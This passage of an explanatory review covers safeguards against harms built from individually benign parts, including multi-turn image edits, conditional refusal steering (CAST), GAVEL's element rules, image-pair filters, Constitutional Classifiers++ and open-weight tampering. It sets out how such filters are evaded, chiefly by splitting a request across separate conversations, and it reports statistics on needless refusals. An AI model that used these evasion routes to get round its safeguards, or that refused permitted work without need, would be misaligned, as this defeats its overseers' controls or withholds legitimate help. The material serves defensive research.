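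It also matters where the safeguards are. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, every refusal to produce a picture came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request before the model could answer. On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, and it produced harmful text in at most 12.7% of cases, less than half its lowest rate for harmful pictures.

### Parts that arrive in one conversation

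In UniSAFE's multi-turn task, the model draws a picture from a first prompt and then edits it over three more turns. Each new picture keeps what the user has already added. In the last turn, the model receives the earlier parts as an image and the final part as text, so a feature-level edit can in principle respond to all of them, unlike a filter that checks only the latest message.

Spreading the request over several turns made little difference for the two commercial systems. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 29.0% of single-edit cases and 31.3% of multi-turn cases. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 51.6% and 53.9%.

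A similar problem can arise in a text conversation. A language model's answer can depend on earlier messages that still fit in the text it can process at once, but the features for the parts may be active at different positions. In the earlier toy example, one message would give (1, 0) for "child" and a later one (0, 1) for "wine". A test for a sum above 1.5 would not trigger at either position, even though the conversation contains both concepts. The model may combine them at a later position, but it doesn't have to.

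A developer could instead record each feature's highest value over the whole conversation. The test would then catch the pair but raise more false alarms. Suppose each part appears independently in 2% of ordinary messages. Both would appear in the same message only 0.04% of the time. In a conversation of 30 messages, each part would appear at least once about 45% of the time, and both would appear about 21% of the time. Many of those conversations would contain unrelated mentions of a child and wine. Classifiers that read the whole exchange can consider whether the mentions are connected, but they are a separate safeguard from feature-level edits.

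### Parts that meet only in the user's hands

An edit has much less to work with when the user asks for each part in a new conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a general account of the problem. Let P be the set of outputs that a provider permits. A filter f checks one output x at a time:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise a permitted replacement, such as a refusal.

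Now suppose that an impermissible whole w has permissible parts e₁, e₂ and so on, and that a structure S specifies how they fit together:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

Even a filter that made no mistakes about P would let all the parts through and wouldn't prevent the whole, because it checks each part without receiving the others or the structure.

Suppose a family uses an assistant to organise a surprise party at one of eight restaurants. The assistant must not reveal which one, but it may tell guests whether to bring a coat for outdoor seating, whether there is parking and whether the menu is vegetarian. Each of the eight possible sets of answers fits exactly one restaurant. No single answer identifies the restaurant, but the guest of honour can ask the three questions in separate conversations and find it by comparing the answers with a list of restaurants, which is the structure S.

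Glukhov and colleagues argue that an output filter can't guarantee secrecy if it permits even two different answers, because the choice between them can carry information and a user can repeat the process. This is a worst case, which assumes that the model reliably follows complicated instructions and that no filter blocks the user's messages. Research on attacks has since studied harmful requests split into innocuous steps, so the general problem isn't purely theoretical.

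The argument also requires the user to know the structure and which parts to ask for. Any text consists of letters, and every useful model must be allowed to output letters. But someone who can ask for the right letters in the right order already knows the text and learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the practical risk depends on the case. It is greatest when the parts are hard to obtain and the structure is easy to find.

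They don't consider methods that use a model's internal representations, though they doubt that such methods could offer guarantees. A simple argument supports this doubt when the parts arrive in separate conversations. Suppose two guests ask whether there is parking, one because she plans to drive and the other because he wants to identify the restaurant. If their messages are identical and the model has no record of earlier conversations, its activations are identical too. Any edit must therefore withhold the answer from both guests or from neither, and withholding it from both causes the same collateral damage as erasing a part.

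An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could avoid this, because the parts might then appear together in a single pass through the model. But the user could ask a second assistant or call the restaurant, and no edit to one model can take those answers into account.

### Measuring what the answers give away

Glukhov and colleagues later argued in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) that developers should measure how much a model's answers help a user infer dangerous information, instead of judging whether each answer is dangerous. On this view, a model that resists every direct request for a secret can give its developer a false sense of safety.

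In the party example, if all eight restaurants are equally likely, the guest of honour has a 12.5% chance of guessing the right one before asking anything. The chance rises to 25% after one answer, 50% after two and 100% after three, because each answer halves the number of possibilities and so provides one bit of information. A filter that judges each answer alone treats the third like the first, whereas a limit on total leakage would take the earlier answers into account.

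Such a limit would also restrict guests with harmless reasons for asking. If the family allowed nobody's chance to rise above 30%, each guest could get an answer to only one of the three questions. A guest who really did need both a coat and a parking space could get an answer about only one of them. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* concludes more generally that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to people with harmless purposes.

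The limit would also be difficult to enforce. The family would have to recognise the same guest across conversations and prevent guests from pooling their answers. It would need to know what each guest had already worked out, since someone who had narrowed the list to two restaurants would start with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. It would have to decide in advance which secret to protect. A company that wants to prevent dangerous inferences in chemistry faces all of these problems.

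Glukhov and colleagues also consider restricting a model to a fixed list of approved inputs and outputs. A provider could then, in principle, check every combination in advance, but there could be too many to check in practice, and the model would become little more than a lookup table. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who can access what and monitoring how people use the system.

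A feature-level edit may still help when the user doesn't know how the parts fit together. That user may ask the model for the overall plan, and a useful request usually has to mention the plan's purpose or several of its parts. The model then processes the parts together in one pass, where an edit may be able to respond to the combination.

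## Safeguards that act only when several features occur together

If the parts of a harmful combination reach a model in a single request, a safeguard can check for the combination before it changes anything. Unlike an always-on edit, a conditional edit changes the model only when its test is met. This is why only a conditional edit could remove the pair in the earlier toy example without affecting anything else.

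The damage to harmless outputs then depends mostly on how accurate the test is. A picture of a vineyard comes out exactly as before unless it triggers a false alarm, so if the test is accurate, the edit can be as crude as an outright refusal.

### A refusal vector with a switch

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed a method for language models called CAST. Ordinary steering adds a "refusal vector" to the activations, which makes a model refuse almost everything. CAST adds the vector only when the prompt passes a test:

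h → h + f(s) × αv

h is the activation, v is the refusal vector and α is its strength. The score s measures how closely h lines up with a condition vector c, which represents a category of prompt. It is the cosine similarity between h and the projection of h onto c. The function f equals 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

Building the safeguard takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts that belong to the category and prompts that don't. For the category "harmful", a language model generated 4,050 prompts, and the researchers paired each with an ordinary instruction.
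2. Average the model's activations over each prompt and find the direction along which the two groups differ most. This is c.
3. Find v in a similar way, using the openings of refusals and of helpful answers.
4. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the two groups of prompts.

In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, CAST runs the test at layer 7. If s is below 0.048, it adds the refusal vector at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24. The test runs only once, while the model processes the prompt, so CAST can't respond to a combination that first appears in the answer.

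The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unedited | Harmful: always on | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: unedited | Harmless: always on | Harmless: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.78% | 100.00% | 90.67% | 0.00% | 96.40% | 2.20% |
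| Danube 3 | 46.22% | 77.11% | 69.78% | 0.60% | 46.00% | 1.80% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.11% | 93.33% | 86.22% | 5.20% | 89.60% | 6.00% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.78% | 99.33% | 88.22% | 0.20% | 94.80% | 6.80% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.33% | 98.00% | 83.33% | 1.00% | 91.80% | 2.40% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.67% | 84.44% | 86.67% | 3.00% | 80.60% | 3.20% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.78% | 99.11% | 83.33% | 2.40% | 98.60% | 3.00% |

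The condition removed nearly all of the needless refusals. In Hermes 2 Pro, it also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 15 points compared with steering that is always on.

The test was fairly easy, though. A typical harmless prompt asked for two countries that use the euro, which is far from borderline. The automatic check also counted any answer containing words such as "harm" or "illegal" as a refusal, so it may have miscounted some answers that complied.

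CAST can combine conditions. A developer can set the model to refuse if a prompt is hate speech *or* asks for a legal opinion, or to refuse everything that is *not* about health. Blocking a harm that arises only from a combination requires *and*, as in "refuse if the prompt involves a child *and* wine". Such a rule would be easy to write, but Lee and colleagues don't report testing one.

A developer could instead build a single condition vector from examples of the whole combination. Two of the paper's results suggest that this would be difficult. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others, and underage drinking is very similar to related harmless subjects. Adding more examples also soon stopped helping, probably because the method relies on distinctions that the model already represents.

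### Rules over a record of elements

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, tested rules that join conditions with *and*. Their method breaks behaviour down into 23 "cognitive elements". Some are things the model does, such as creating content or building trust. Some are instructions it gives the user, such as to click on something, and others are topics, such as taxation.

A detector learns to recognize each element separately. To collect examples of threats, for instance, the researchers gave the model short threatening sentences and told it to revise them while thinking about making threats. They recorded the outputs of the model's attention layers as it wrote. They trained a small neural network on about 300 samples per element to estimate which elements are present at each token (a word or part of a word).

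This approach doesn't require examples of every combination, but detectors trained on isolated elements might fail when several occur together. In 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected, the network marked more than one element at the same token. This shows that it can mark overlapping elements, but not how often each mark was correct.

GAVEL keeps a record with one entry per element. An entry changes from 0 to 1 once the element has appeared anywhere in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation. A rule is a logical formula over this record. The published rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information) is:

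create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

A request for a poem meets only the first half of the rule. Instructions for resetting a password might meet only the second half, because they tell the user to click a button. A fake bank message that asks customers to enter their details meets both halves, and so does an office picnic invitation that tells people to click a link for directions.

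The record also doesn't show how the elements are related. Someone might ask for a birthday poem and, ten messages later, ask which personal details belong on a passport form. The conversation would meet both halves of the rule, though the two requests are unrelated. Like the threshold test in the toy example, a rule for "child and wine and drinking" would also flag a family dinner where only the parents drink. Adding an element for "the child is the one drinking" would help, but someone would then have to build a detector for that relation.

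### GAVEL against other detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, three kinds of scam and racist content. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The harmless set for racism, for example, included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. The researchers set aside 50 of the harmful conversations for each kind to choose thresholds.

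The table gives averages over the nine categories for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones left alone, so guessing scores 0.50. The category classifier also uses activations, but it learns each kind of misuse as a whole. RepBending and Circuit Breakers change how a model responds to harmful requests, so the researchers counted a refusal as a detection.

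| Method | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 (reads text) | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Category classifier | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| RepBending | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI's moderation service (reads text) | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CAST, used only as a detector | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The comparison with the category classifier is the most useful because both methods use the same model's activations. Splitting misuse into elements raised balanced accuracy by four points and nearly eliminated false alarms. CAST did far worse here than in its own paper, partly because these harmless conversations were much more similar to the harmful ones. It also had to judge long conversations instead of single prompts.

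The test favoured GAVEL in some ways. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, and the researchers set thresholds partly using conversations from the same nine categories. The false-alarm rate seems sensitive to details of the set-up. In a separate comparison of activation types, the version using attention outputs had false-alarm rates of 9% for racism and 14% for online shopping scams.

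GAVEL's results on ordinary conversations were less impressive. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of conversations from one public collection, DialogueSum, and 8.8% from another, UltraChat. A company could use a detector with the higher error rate to select conversations for a closer check, but not to block them, because it would block about one ordinary conversation in eleven.

A model that reads the text can also detect misuse well. GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plainly worded misuse when the researchers told it what to look for. GAVEL did better on a subtler case in which an assistant slipped self-promotion into medical advice. Its rule flagged conversations that combined trust-building with healthcare, and it caught 73% of these cases, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GAVEL added only about 0.2 milliseconds to the 32 milliseconds Mistral-7B took per token.

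When a rule is met, GAVEL can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations. The GAVEL paper tests only the detection, on the grounds that methods for the response already exist. The CAST paper does test an edit, but not a rule that requires two conditions at once. A developer could presumably combine the two methods, but neither paper shows how well the combination would work or how it would affect the rest of an answer.

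One advantage of rules is that a developer can cover an unseen combination by writing one line, without retraining, if detectors for its elements already exist. But 23 elements form 253 pairs, and someone still has to decide which of them are harmful. Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool in which language models write the elements and rules from a description of the misuse. It caught 97% of the political-risk examples taken from an existing test set, but someone still has to write the description.

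### Filters for harmful pairs of images

Image generators usually have filters that check the prompt or the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues tested several on TwoHamsters, using harmful pictures from FLUX.1 and a smaller number of safe ones. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published recall (the share of harmful pictures that a filter caught), precision and accuracy.

| Filter | What it checks | Recall | Safe pictures wrongly flagged |
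|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Picture | 0.00% | 0% |
| nsfw-I | Picture | 0.60% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.46% | about 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.74% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.86% | about 1% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.93% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.10% | about 35% |

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught none of the harmful pictures. It checks for explicit content, and a picture of a child with a glass of wine contains none.

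The ensemble has a recall of 92.10%, but it raises too many false alarms to be a solution. Its published precision is as high as 96.82% only because the test set had more than ten harmful pictures for every safe one. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the ensemble would wrongly flag about 380 harmless requests for each harmful picture it caught. Nearly all of these false alarms come from the prompt filter, which also cannot check a picture that is circulating without its prompt.

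The ensemble also doesn't seem to judge the prompt and picture jointly. If the two filters worked separately, their misses were independent, and a flag from either counted as a detection, the expected recall would be 92.03%, almost exactly the published figure.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the picture filters on TwoHamsters. In one version, the test set contained the same harmful pairs as the training set but in different prompts. In the other, it contained only pairs absent from training.

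| Filter | Recall before fine-tuning | Recall on familiar pairs | Recall on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the large drop on unseen pairs. But both filters still caught far more of these pictures than they did before fine-tuning, so they must have learned something that carries over between pairs.

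The filters may have handled unseen pairs without understanding harm. One pair involving a child could be in the training set and another in the test set, which would make the unseen pair partly familiar. The filters may also have learned to treat any picture with two prominent subjects as suspicious. MultiHeaded's scores fit this second explanation, since they imply that about half of the pictures it flagged in the test on unseen pairs were safe. A test with many harmless pairs, such as a child with a bottle of milk, would help show whether the explanation is right.

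### Judging the request and the answer together

A developer can also train a classifier to judge a whole exchange instead of listing elements. Anthropic does this for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first "Constitutional Classifiers" learned from examples that a language model generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making certain restricted chemicals. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer.

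*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with one that evaluates the answer in the context of the request, while the model is still writing. This matters for combination harms because a request and an answer can each look harmless alone. The single classifier used 50% more compute than the pair, so the team added a first stage that uses less.

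The first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's own activations from every layer. It is cheap because the model has already computed them. By the paper's estimate, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

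final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, but only one may later become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token t in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. Tokens with low average scores then contribute little to the total error, so the probe can keep its score low during the opening and raise it only once the exchange becomes harmful.

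The table compares four versions of the system. Cost is relative to the separate classifiers. The last column shows how many serious failures people found per thousand attempts when Anthropic asked them to defeat the safeguards.

| System | Relative cost | Live traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
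| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final version ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so false refusals affected at most that share.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this with the first generation, which increased refusals by 0.38% and computation by 23.7%, and reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation. The drop in refusals looks smaller in the paper's table, where the team's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Judging the exchange as a whole about halved that rate. Adding the probe then reversed part of that reduction but required much less computation.

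The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's failure rate, they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the difference.

False refusals will probably also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be wrongly refused much more often than the average rate suggests.

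Constitutional Classifiers++ uses activations to detect harm but doesn't edit them. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer. It covers only the subjects in its written rules, and the published tests don't separately measure harms that come from combining benign parts. It also can't detect a combination when a user collects the parts in separate conversations.

### When the user controls the weights

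CAST, GAVEL, image filters and exchange classifiers all run alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave them out, just as they can leave out the clamping edits for language models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable for someone who has the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can delete the code meant to prevent harmful uses.

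These safeguards can still be useful for open-weight models. A company that hosts one for customers controls how it runs, so it can add a conditional edit or a classifier. The safeguard then applies to the company's customers, but not to someone who runs the same model on their own computer.

That person's copy keeps only the safeguards the developer built into the weights. Filtering the training data has given some of the best results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter language models whose developers removed texts about dangerous biology before training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such material, more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods hold for only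 several hundred steps.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on images of children wearing glasses, where filtering gave open-weight models almost no protection. The results probably differ because a model can learn what a child looks like from a modest number of pictures, whereas specialist biology is a large body of knowledge. Casper and colleagues likewise report that, across studies, filtering out whole scientific domains gives more durable protection than filtering out simple behaviours or niche topics. Results vary even for technical knowledge, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

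Filtering is also particularly weak against combination harms, because the benign parts stay in the training data. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter let through as harmless. They also expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering take a lot of resources.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first offering it only through its own service and publishing the weights later. During the first stage, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, including harmful combinations nobody had listed, and change the model in response. After publishing the weights, it can't recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should therefore set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities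 before an open release. For a model whose safety depends on a conditional edit, that means testing it with the edit switched off.
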